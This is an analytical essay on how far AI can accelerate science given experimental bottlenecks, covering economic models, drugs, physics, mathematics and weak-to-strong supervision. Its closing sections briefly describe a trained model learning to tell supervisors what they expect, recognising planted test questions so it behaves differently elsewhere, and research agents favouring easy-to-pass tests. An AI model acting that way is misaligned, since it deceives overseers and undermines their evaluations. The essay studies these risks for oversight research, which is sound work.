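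The ideas came from a model released in 2024, and newer models may well propose better research. But the reviewers made the mistake in the first round of scores, and they were specialists who had read much of the relevant literature. Wen's system later did better than such specialists at picking which of two ideas would work, after training on thousands of finished comparisons that were in the record only because somebody had already run the experiments.

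## How much experiments slow each field

Wen's system could help a laboratory choose its experiments, but how much time that saves depends on how much of the work consists of experiments. Suppose researchers spend 60 weeks of a 100-week project running experiments and the other 40 reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI did everything except the experiments instantly, the project would still take 60 weeks, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

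Now suppose AI also chose the tests so well that a fifth of the experiments were enough. They would take 12 weeks instead of 60, and the project would go about eight times as fast. If AI chose better tests without speeding up the thinking, the project would still take 40 + 12 = 52 weeks, and either improvement alone would less than double the speed.

People who think scientists underuse existing data would find the fivefold cut plausible because, in their view, published results already make many experiments unnecessary. Those who stress new observations would reply that the remaining 12 weeks are all experiments, so only faster testing could save more time. They would also doubt the cut, because the models tested in SciPredict could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones. People who think explanations are scarce would credit the cut to whoever thought of a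 theory that a few tests could settle.

The calculation assumes that researchers run experiments one after another and that each takes about the same time. A laboratory that runs 50 tests at once would save money but no time by running only ten. The 60 percent figure is also only an example. Instant thinking would make a project 1.1 times as fast if experiments take 90 percent of its time, and ten times as fast if they take 10 percent.

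### When testing capacity limits discovery

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models the choice of tests, using the example of a company looking for a molecule that binds to a particular protein. An AI system, or a chemist's intuition, gives each candidate a probability of success, q. Each test costs c, expressed as a fraction of what a success is worth. The company should start with the most promising candidate and work down the list. It should stop when a test succeeds, or when the next candidate's q is below c, since testing that candidate would cost more than it returns on average.

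Suppose four candidates each have a 20 percent chance of working and the rest are not worth testing. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If the company tests them one at a time and stops at the first success, it runs about three tests on average. If better predictions pick out four candidates with a 50 percent chance each, the chance of success rises to 94 percent and the average number of tests falls to 1.9, which saves time and money.

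Better predictions can also increase the demand for testing. If AI instead found eight candidates with a 20 percent chance each, the company would succeed 83 percent of the time but would run 4.2 tests on average. A company that could run only three tests would gain nothing from the longer list. In this model, the gain is therefore large where AI ranks candidates much better than people do and laboratories can run the extra tests that become worthwhile. It is small where data are too sparse to improve the ranking, or where testing capacity stays fixed.

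The basic model leaves out differences in the value of successes, false positives, and rivals working on the same problem. It also fixes the set of candidates, so nobody thinks of a new kind of drug. This last omission matters most to people who think discovery is limited mainly by a shortage of explanations.

Some evidence suggests that prediction creates work for laboratories. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. In materials science, predictions can far outnumber tests. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, identified 380,000 crystals as probably stable. In 2023 the A-Lab claimed to have made about 40 materials in 17 days, though this is disputed. At that rate, the A-Lab would need more than 400 years to make all of GNoME's crystals.

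Picking the useful materials out of the 380,000 also takes tests. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to train a model that looks for materials able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the candidates it identified had problems binding the gas, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the scientists replied that they had set out to try new techniques, not to identify materials conclusively. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026), who leads research at Google, acknowledges that some breakthroughs in simulation have not matched reality.

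Slow tests also change how companies search. If each test takes years, a company can't wait for one result before starting the next, so it runs several at once and pays for all of them. With the four good candidates above, that means four tests every time instead of an average of 1.9. Agrawal and colleagues show that companies may settle either on slow tests in parallel or on fast tests in sequence, because faster tests are worth most to those who run them in sequence. An industry can get stuck with slow, parallel tests even when fast, sequential ones would produce more. New materials typically take 10 to 20 years of research to reach the market. The economists think governments may have to help pay for the switch to fast, sequential testing.

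### The slowest essential task

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Chad Jones (2026) studies the same problem for the whole economy. He observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation to do or which hypothesis to test, and Jones calls such tasks weak links.

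Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much they matter. If machines become infinitely good at a share s of the work and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, output depends only on the scarcest task. When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same result as the 100-week project, because the times of successive stages add up. If thinking is 40 percent of the work, perfect thinking then multiplies output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With the same 40 percent, it multiplies output by only 1.2 if σ is 0.3 but by 4.6 if σ is 0.75, and the gain has no limit once σ reaches 1.

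Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 for the American economy. At that value, machines that did 95 percent of all tasks infinitely well would multiply output by only about 3.6. In their simulations, growth becomes explosive only after machines take over the last tasks as well.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this disagreement about weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13 percent a year in 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent, arguing that more general AI would remove the weak links sooner.

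That objection is partly valid for science, where researchers can sometimes drop a slow task instead of speeding it up, for example by replacing a test on animals with one on cells. Jones and Tonetti also chose their value of σ for whole industries, not for laboratories. But a slow task that researchers can't drop, such as finding out whether a drug is safe in people, limits progress in the way they describe.

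Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These factors differ so much between fields that an average for all of science would mean little.

| Field | What existing records can supply | What people must newly observe | How long a test takes |
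|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Axioms, theorems and methods of proof | Nothing | Seconds to days for a computer to check a formal proof |
| Materials science | Known structures and properties, and the physics needed for simulations | Whether people can make a predicted material, and whether it works | Hours to weeks for a sample, years for a product |
| Drug development | Genetic data, protein structures and the results of earlier trials | Whether a drug is safe and effective in people | Months to years for one trial, about ten years for the full series |
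| Fundamental physics | Well-tested theories and stored data from earlier experiments | What happens at higher energies or greater precision | Years on an existing machine, decades if physicists need a new one |
| AI research | Papers, code and the results of earlier training runs | How a new method performs when researchers train a model with it | Minutes to months of computer time |

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

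Mathematicians can work from their axioms without new observations, and in 2026 AI systems settled several of the field's most famous questions. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds without an outside force.

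Later that month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding up certain products. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

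A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November 2026. This 1859 conjecture says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. By 2004 computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros, and all were where Riemann expected. Mathematicians had plenty of evidence but, as with Popper's swans, no number of examples could prove the hypothesis. They lacked an argument, so the case fits the view that ideas are scarcer than data.

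Mathematics also lets many agents work at once. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did in less than four days what would take a single agent about a century. But a problem isn't always easy just because it needs no experiments. The question of whether P equals NP, a better-known relative of VP ≠ VNP, was still open in late November.

### Drug development

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks mainly for safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The American industry group BIO and its partners analysed trials from 2011 to 2020. On average the phases took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and regulators took another 1.3 years to review the results, making 10.5 years in all.

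Most drugs fail along the way. In the same analysis, 52 percent passed phase 1, 29 percent of those passed phase 2, and 58 percent of the remainder passed phase 3. Regulators approved 91 percent of the drugs that companies then submitted. The overall success rate is the product of these figures:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

Companies therefore take about 13 drugs into trials for each one that reaches patients, and they pay for all 13. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a new drug cost a median of $985 million, including spending on failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. The consulting firm Deloitte put the average for 20 large companies at about $2.2 billion in 2024.

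If the work before the trials takes five years and AI did all of it instantly, a new drug would take 10.5 years instead of 15.5, so development would be only about 1.5 times as fast. If AI also helped companies choose better drugs and doubled the success rate in phase 2, they would need to test about six drugs for each approval instead of 13. The same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although each would still take about ten years from the start of trials.

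Existing data can help companies choose which drugs to test. In 2024 Eric Minikel, Matthew Nelson and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from their first trials to approval if human genetics had linked the drug's target to the disease. They studied drugs that companies had already chosen, so using genetics to choose new ones may not bring the same improvement. But the result is good evidence that existing data can prevent failed trials.

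Drugs designed with AI have had mixed results. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials finished by the end of 2023 and found that 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase 1 but only four of ten in phase 2. The phase 1 success rate is well above the industry average, but the phase 2 rate is only slightly above it, and with ten drugs the difference could easily be chance. AI may be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at working out which molecules will treat a disease.

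The best-known success is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and to design the drug. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Both groups had fewer than 20 patients, so confirming the benefit will require a larger and longer trial.

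In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The drug's designers relied on software that combines simulations of molecular physics with machine learning, so it is debatable how much AI contributed. In May 2025 the company Recursion gave up on REC-994, an existing compound that its AI had suggested for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early brain scans had suggested improvement, but longer follow-up did not confirm it.

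Testing and manufacturing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took much longer than designing it, even though testing went faster than usual. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design in January 2020, two days after they got the virus's genetic sequence. They could do this because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after 11 months of testing and manufacturing.

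Eleven months is still far less than ten years, because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped the trial phases, and volunteers were easy to find. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from money and organisation, not biology. But Moderna's final trial, in about 30,000 people, could not show whether the vaccine worked until enough of them had caught the virus. The main analysis used 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had been rarer, the trial would have taken longer, no matter who had designed the vaccine.

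### Fundamental physics

General relativity and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and most forces, fit nearly every measurement physicists have made. Both are probably incomplete, because they do not explain dark matter or combine gravity with quantum mechanics. But physicists have few failed predictions they can use to work out what is missing. Agrawal and colleagues describe the field as "anomaly-sparse" and expect AI to help theorists less than it helps biologists.

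Theorists have so few anomalies to explain that they quickly propose more explanations than the data can support. In December 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at one energy. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what new particle might be responsible. By August 2016 the teams had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

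The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complains in *Lost in Math* (2018) that theorists who lack decisive data judge theories by their beauty. Many expected the LHC to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, an elegant extension of the Standard Model, but it has found none. The failure to find them rules out some versions of the theory, but not others that predict heavier particles.

Getting decisive data in particle physics can take a whole career. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1994, and the machine first collided protons in 2009. A proposed successor in a 91-kilometre tunnel would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs and start operating in the late 2040s. It would still fall far short of the energies at which physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to matter equally, which are nearly a million billion times those of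 the LHC. Cheaper experiments might be able to detect effects predicted by some theories, so a clever proposal could save decades, but somebody would still have to run the experiment.

Stored data can't fully make up for the shortage. Each second, bunches of protons cross inside the LHC's detectors up to 40 million times, and the teams can keep only a few thousand of these events. AI now helps them choose which ones. If a new particle appears only in discarded events, no later analysis of the stored data will find it.

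Physicists sometimes wait for a calculation rather than an experiment. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. In 2021 a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the magnet's strength and found that it differed from the accepted prediction by enough to suggest unknown particles. The team's final result, in 2025, was accurate to 127 parts per billion. But that year theorists revised the prediction using new supercomputer calculations, and the discrepancy largely disappeared. The prediction is now about four times as uncertain as the measurement, so on this question physicists would gain more from better calculations than from another experiment.

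### AI research

Experiments in AI research are run on computers. To test a new training method, a researcher trains a model with it and measures the result. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that in software, AI can go from question to test thousands of times without touching the physical world. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they need expensive chips, and large runs can occupy thousands of them for weeks.

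AI already does much of the other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI a day.

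An earlier report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows that in August each researcher who ran experiments ran more of them than in any other month since records began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of coding agents, but OpenAI had also acquired many more chips, so the figures don't show which mattered more. The company calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

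A security problem that month gave some evidence that compute was scarce. After signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, though these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

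Both sides of the dispute over compute can cite *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, less than outsiders had usually estimated. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because researchers use a lot of compute to find out which algorithms are better.

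AI researchers also run on the same chips as the experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory short of compute should use all its chips for experiments unless AI researchers have better ideas than the best people. On this argument, AI researchers help by predicting which experiments will work, which raises the gain on the 100-week project from 1.7 times to eight times.

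OpenAI's behaviour suggests that this is too strict. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. They mostly write code, fix faults and monitor training runs. An agent that stops a broken run early can save more compute than it uses, even if it never has an original idea.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, researchers can train a model of a given ability with a sixth of the compute they needed a year earlier, and can run six times as many experiments on such models with the same total compute. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones. If researchers have to test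 ideas on models close to the largest in use, each experiment will need more compute as those models grow.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ for AI research, using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute alike, σ was about 2.6, which means that enough extra thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments, σ was close to zero, so extra thinking would hardly help. Which estimate to use depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones.

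## Which superhuman research tasks could have answers in text

When chips, patients or telescope time are scarce, it helps to know which questions researchers could answer without them. This also matters to people who supervise a model doing research beyond human ability, because the model can get from text only the answers that the text states or implies. Sorting individual questions by where their answers can be found is more useful than sorting whole fields, which are too broad. Drug developers, for example, ask some questions that could be answered from existing publications and others that need a trial.

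### Five kinds of question

Some answers are already published where few people look. In October 2025, mathematicians using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of Paul Erdős's problems that a website still listed as open. An OpenAI executive announced them as new solutions, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The search was still superhuman in one respect, because no mathematician can read everything.

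Other answers follow from combining published claims, as Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine did. Swanson looked for such links between a few pairs of medical specialties, and someone could ask a model to look for them between every pair.

A third group of answers is in stored measurements but not in text. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported the first known fast radio burst, a pulse of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second, which the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. Nobody had written about the burst before, so a model trained on all text published by 2006 could not have learned about it, but a model with access to the recordings might have found it.

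Some answers follow from known premises, but only after long calculation, as the best moves in chess follow from its rules. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, though the program had never seen a human game. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people. Four of the world's top grandmasters all did better on test positions after studying examples of these concepts. People can therefore learn from a system that plays far better than they do, at least where the answers come from calculation.

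Finally, some questions can't be answered without new observations. Astronomers have good evidence that Jupiter's moon Europa has an ocean under its ice, but no instrument has sampled the water. Existing data fit an ocean with or without microbes.

### Cases that are hard to place

A new use for an old drug usually begins as a connection between published claims. In early 2020, doctors had published reasons to try two old drugs against COVID-19. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, blocked the virus in laboratory cells. Dexamethasone, a steroid, reduces inflammation. But studies of steroids in earlier viral epidemics had given mixed results, and the World Health Organization advised against using steroids routinely.

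The British trial that later tested baricitinib also tested dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those who received dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those who received only the usual care. Hydroxychloroquine did not help, as 27 percent of the patients who received it died, compared with 25 percent of those who didn't. The literature could have suggested trying both drugs, but it did not contain the results, so finding out whether an old drug works for a new disease takes new observations. Hospital records offer a partial exception, because millions of people may already have taken the drug for something else, and their records may show an unexpected benefit. But people who take a drug differ from people who don't, and the records may not reveal which difference mattered.

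A room-temperature superconductor is harder to classify. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, usually only when it is very cold. Physicists have known the equations for electrons and atomic nuclei since the 1920s, so in principle a long enough calculation would identify every superconductor. Calculations do sometimes predict superconductors correctly. In 2014 Chinese researchers calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at about 200 kelvin (−73°C) under enormous pressure, and in 2015 a German team measured superconductivity at 203 kelvin.

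Physicists have also missed calculations they could have done. Chemists had been making magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 kelvin, a very high temperature for such a simple compound. Within weeks, theorists had explained much of this superconductivity with existing methods. But those methods do not work for every family of materials. Physicists still had no agreed theory of copper-based superconductors decades after their discovery in 1986. A calculation also may not show whether anyone can make the material.

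The search for a room-temperature superconductor therefore depends partly on long calculation, but mostly on observation until the calculations cover more materials. A published claim would not settle whether a material is one. In 2023 Korean researchers announced that a material called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature, but other laboratories traced the most striking signs to an impurity, copper sulphide.

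The side effects of a new molecule need observation because nobody has taken it yet. Text can still support a forecast. Chemists know, for instance, that drugs which block a certain potassium channel in heart cells can disturb the heartbeat, and they can check a new molecule for that. Rare effects are much harder to anticipate, and even trials often miss them. If an effect strikes one person in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes at least one case is:

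1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

Predictions from animal tests can also fail badly. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were critically ill. Researchers later found that some human immune cells carry the antibody's target, which is missing from the same type of cell in those monkeys.

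Finding out whether an untried training method will make a model honest also takes an experiment, because the trained model does not exist yet. Papers on similar methods can support a forecast. The experiment needs only computers, but its result is hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues define an honest model as one that reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. They warn that training might instead produce a model that predicts what its human supervisor would say.

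That model and a well-informed honest one give different answers only where the supervisor is wrong, and there the supervisor would mark the honest answer as a mistake. Researchers could test which model they have by misleading supervisors about some questions to which the researchers know the answers, but a model that recognised the planted questions might behave differently on others.

### A project that needed several kinds of answer

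Most research projects contain more than one kind of question. In 1969 Tu Youyou began leading a Beijing team that searched traditional Chinese medicine for a malaria drug. They collected about 2,000 recipes and tested more than 380 herbal extracts on infected mice. An extract of qinghao, or sweet wormwood, looked promising at first, but later tests gave much weaker results.

Tu went back to the old books. The recipe in a fourth-century handbook of emergency prescriptions was to soak qinghao in water, wring it out and drink the juice. Tu noticed that this involved no heating and guessed that heat was destroying the active ingredient. The team switched to ether, which boils at 35°C, and in October 1971 the new extract cleared the parasites from every infected mouse. Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves to check that it was safe, and in 1972 the team treated 21 patients.

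The recipe had been in books for some 1,600 years, but the fact that it didn't use heat meant little until someone had seen other extracts fail. Tu's guess drew on both the recipe and those failures, and tests in mice and patients were needed to confirm it. A model that had memorised the handbook could have suggested the cold extraction, but without the team's unpublished results it would have had little reason to pick that recipe out of 2,000.

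### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues trained a strong student model on a weak supervisor's labels for 22 language tasks, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the first move, and comparisons of chatbot replies.

The labels don't indicate which of them are wrong, so with unlimited training the student should learn to reproduce every mistake and do no better than its supervisor. The experiments showed early signs of this. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse, before it had gone through all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. But the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have.

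Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. The extra reward for confidence reduced this copying further, because it let the student keep a firm prediction even when the label contradicted it.

Supervisors of research may be able to judge only the easier cases. In a side experiment, researchers tested a version of this problem by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles in general, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models without this training. On several language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples did well on harder ones.

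Burns and colleagues pointed out that their experiments might make the problem look too easy because of what they call pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text probably included simple science questions much like those in one of the tests, along with people's answers. The strong model would already have been trained on examples of the task done well, and the weak labels might only have had to indicate which task to do. Text contains few demonstrations of research that no human can do, so that ability may be harder to draw out.

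To avoid the problem, the researchers ran a test with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned without labels by matching different views of the same picture. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a final layer to turn their internal activity into categories. They then tested the students on 10,000 other photographs.

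| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Stronger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The stronger student scored higher but left more of its ability unused. A better training method can recover some of that ability. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) repeated the experiment with the stronger student, fitted the final layer differently, and exceeded 64.2 percent.

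The test is good evidence that weak labels can draw out an ability that nobody demonstrated to the student. But some human influence remains, because DINO's training pictures also came from ImageNet. ImageNet's creators gathered the pictures by searching the web for the category names, so the choice of pictures already reflected those categories.

### Two meanings of "latent"

Each photograph in the DINO test showed the object that the student had to name, whereas the answer to a research question may depend on something nobody has recorded. Burns and colleagues use "latent" for an ability that the model acquired without seeing anyone demonstrate it, but a latent answer is a fact that existing records imply.

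A model can have superhuman skills without having latent answers to research questions, and vice versa. A model trained on everything written by the spring of 2020 might have had medical skills that no doctor had ever shown, but it could not have contained the result of the dexamethasone trial. The link between magnesium and migraine was a latent answer before Swanson published it, but connecting the papers took only the kind of reasoning common in medical reviews. The DINO test therefore makes it more plausible that supervisors could draw out superhuman skill, but it provides no evidence that they could draw out facts the training data do not imply.

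*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the supervisor's contribution is easy to tell from the student's. The researchers used a weaker model, Falcon 7B, to show GPT-3.5 how to answer questions like a pirate. When they asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon replied in pirate style but named John Wayne. They then showed GPT-3.5 some of Falcon's answers and asked it the same question. It kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. Falcon's answers had shown GPT-3.5 what kind of answer the researchers wanted, and GPT-3.5 already had the fact from its training.

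### What the theory proves

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a student model that is right 60 percent of the time could learn from a supervisor that is right 70 percent of the time and reach 75 percent because the two models know different things. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a version of this for a simple model, in which the student keeps a difficult, general skill from pretraining and learns an easier, specialised one from its supervisor. The student can lose the difficult skill if training goes on too long.

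Two papers from 2026 examine more closely what the student must already have learned. Awano and Suzuki represent each input as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The right judgement depends on one direction in that space. Pretraining has not taught the student this direction, but it has narrowed the search to a smaller space with s dimensions. The supervisor is already close to the right direction.

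Under these assumptions, the student can find the direction from a number of examples that grows roughly as s^1.5 and barely depends on d. It also keeps the features it learned for other tasks. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the student's best-placed units came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps. When the same student trained in the ordinary way on correct answers, the corresponding units still had not settled on it after 20 million steps.

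In the proof, the student's advantage over its supervisor is that it learns the supervisor's task without losing its ability to do others. The proof does not show that the student becomes better than the supervisor at that task, because the supervisor's error limits the guaranteed accuracy. Awano and Suzuki also assume that nearly all the training examples come from the relevant smaller space, and they analyse only the first of the network's two layers.

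*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares students with and without pretraining. It also assumes one right direction, and it models pretraining as finding the direction in which the data vary most. If the two directions are close enough, the pretrained student starts where even flawed labels move it towards the right direction, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop its progress. A student that starts in a random direction fails to learn a hard task even from correct labels if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

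For three typical networks, they calculated that the student is guaranteed to succeed only if it starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction. In simulations, it succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. The theory still assumes that the data's main pattern is relevant to the task, which is not guaranteed for a new research question.

Yao and colleagues then tested versions of two real language models saved at many points during pretraining, 154 of one model and 317 of the other. Each version had about seven billion parameters and learned from a one-billion-parameter supervisor model to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. Roughly the first 15 versions of the first model did not learn to judge more accurately than their supervisor. Later versions did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

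This supports the idea that training on weak labels makes use of what the model learned in pretraining. But a model that has read more text has also seen more demonstrations of the task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better general features from that of leakage. It also covers only judgements of chatbot replies. Other theorists have proved that a student can outdo its supervisor without pretraining, for instance when the student is a larger network and its training stops early. Pretraining is therefore essential in the model that Yao and colleagues analyse, but not in every case.

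Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that, under suitable conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. One condition that matters for research is that some combination of the student's pretrained features gives exactly the right answer. This was not true even in their own experiments, where students trained on correct labels still made mistakes. It would fail completely for a question about a new drug if the student represented two molecules identically but only one of them damaged the liver.

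### What supervisors could draw out

Weak labels can therefore do different things for the five kinds of question.

| Where the answer is | What weak labels might draw out of a model trained on text | What the supervisor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| In an obscure publication | The answer, if the model retained it | The original publication |
| In several publications that nobody has joined | The connection between them | Each claim, and whether together they support the conclusion |
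| In stored measurements only | Skill at analysing data, but not the answer | The data and the analysis |
| At the end of a long calculation | Skill at calculating or proving | The proof or calculation, by computer where possible |
| In no existing record | A forecast | The proposed test and the evidence from it |

Labels can also add new information. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by having a model label its own examples. Their method searched for labels that were consistent with one another and each predictable from the rest. One task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60 percent of the time, but a model trained on its own labels reached 80 percent, the same as one trained on correct labels. The method drew out an ability that people lack, although the posts came from a widely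 used public collection, so leakage of the answers into the model's earlier training data may have helped.

The method failed on a task that the researchers had designed to be impossible. They decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better, and it did no better than guessing. Because the researchers had made up the preference, the model could have learned it only from them, much as it could learn the outcome of a new experiment only from someone who had run it.

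A supervisor also cannot reliably tell from the model's output which kind of question it is answering. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about what a government ought to do. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the political claims, which have no agreed answer. None of the methods they tested did this reliably, so a confident reply is weak evidence that the model contains the answer.

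The share of the gap recovered can mislead in the same way. Suppose existing records allow at best 70 percent accuracy in predicting which drugs will work, and a supervisor achieves 60 percent. A student that reaches 70 percent has closed the whole gap but is still wrong about three drugs in ten. Better supervision cannot raise that accuracy, though new measurements might.

Questions that need observation are in one way easier for a weak supervisor, because the observation provides the correct label. Doctors did not have to understand how dexamethasone acts on the lungs to count how many patients survived. The supervisor still has to judge whether the test would have come out differently if the hypothesis were false, and whether the evidence is complete. This takes care when the model also designs the test, because training that rewards confirmed hypotheses would favour tests that are easy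 to pass.

### When a forecast is enough

People often act on forecasts without waiting for certainty, so a good forecast may be most of what they want from a model. How accurate it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a right choice of experiment saves a week and a wrong one wastes a week, any forecast better than a coin toss helps. But if acting on a wrong forecast does 20 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the forecast has to be right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95 percent of the time. Choosing a first dose for healthy volunteers is closer to the second case.

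A weak supervisor can also check forecasts without understanding how the model makes them. Suppose a model gives each of 100 outcomes an 80 percent chance. If its probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent, between 72 and 88 of them will usually happen. A result of 60 would show that the model was overconfident. People could therefore use a hundred experiments to judge how far to trust thousands of similar forecasts, which strongly supports the view that forecasts would meet much of the need.

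The argument is weaker for new kinds of question, because a good record on older ones may not carry over. It also requires someone to check which forecasts came true. This is easy for a forecast about the strength of a material, but not for a forecast that a training method will make a model honest. People would need a test that distinguishes an honest model from one that has learned to say what they expect to hear.
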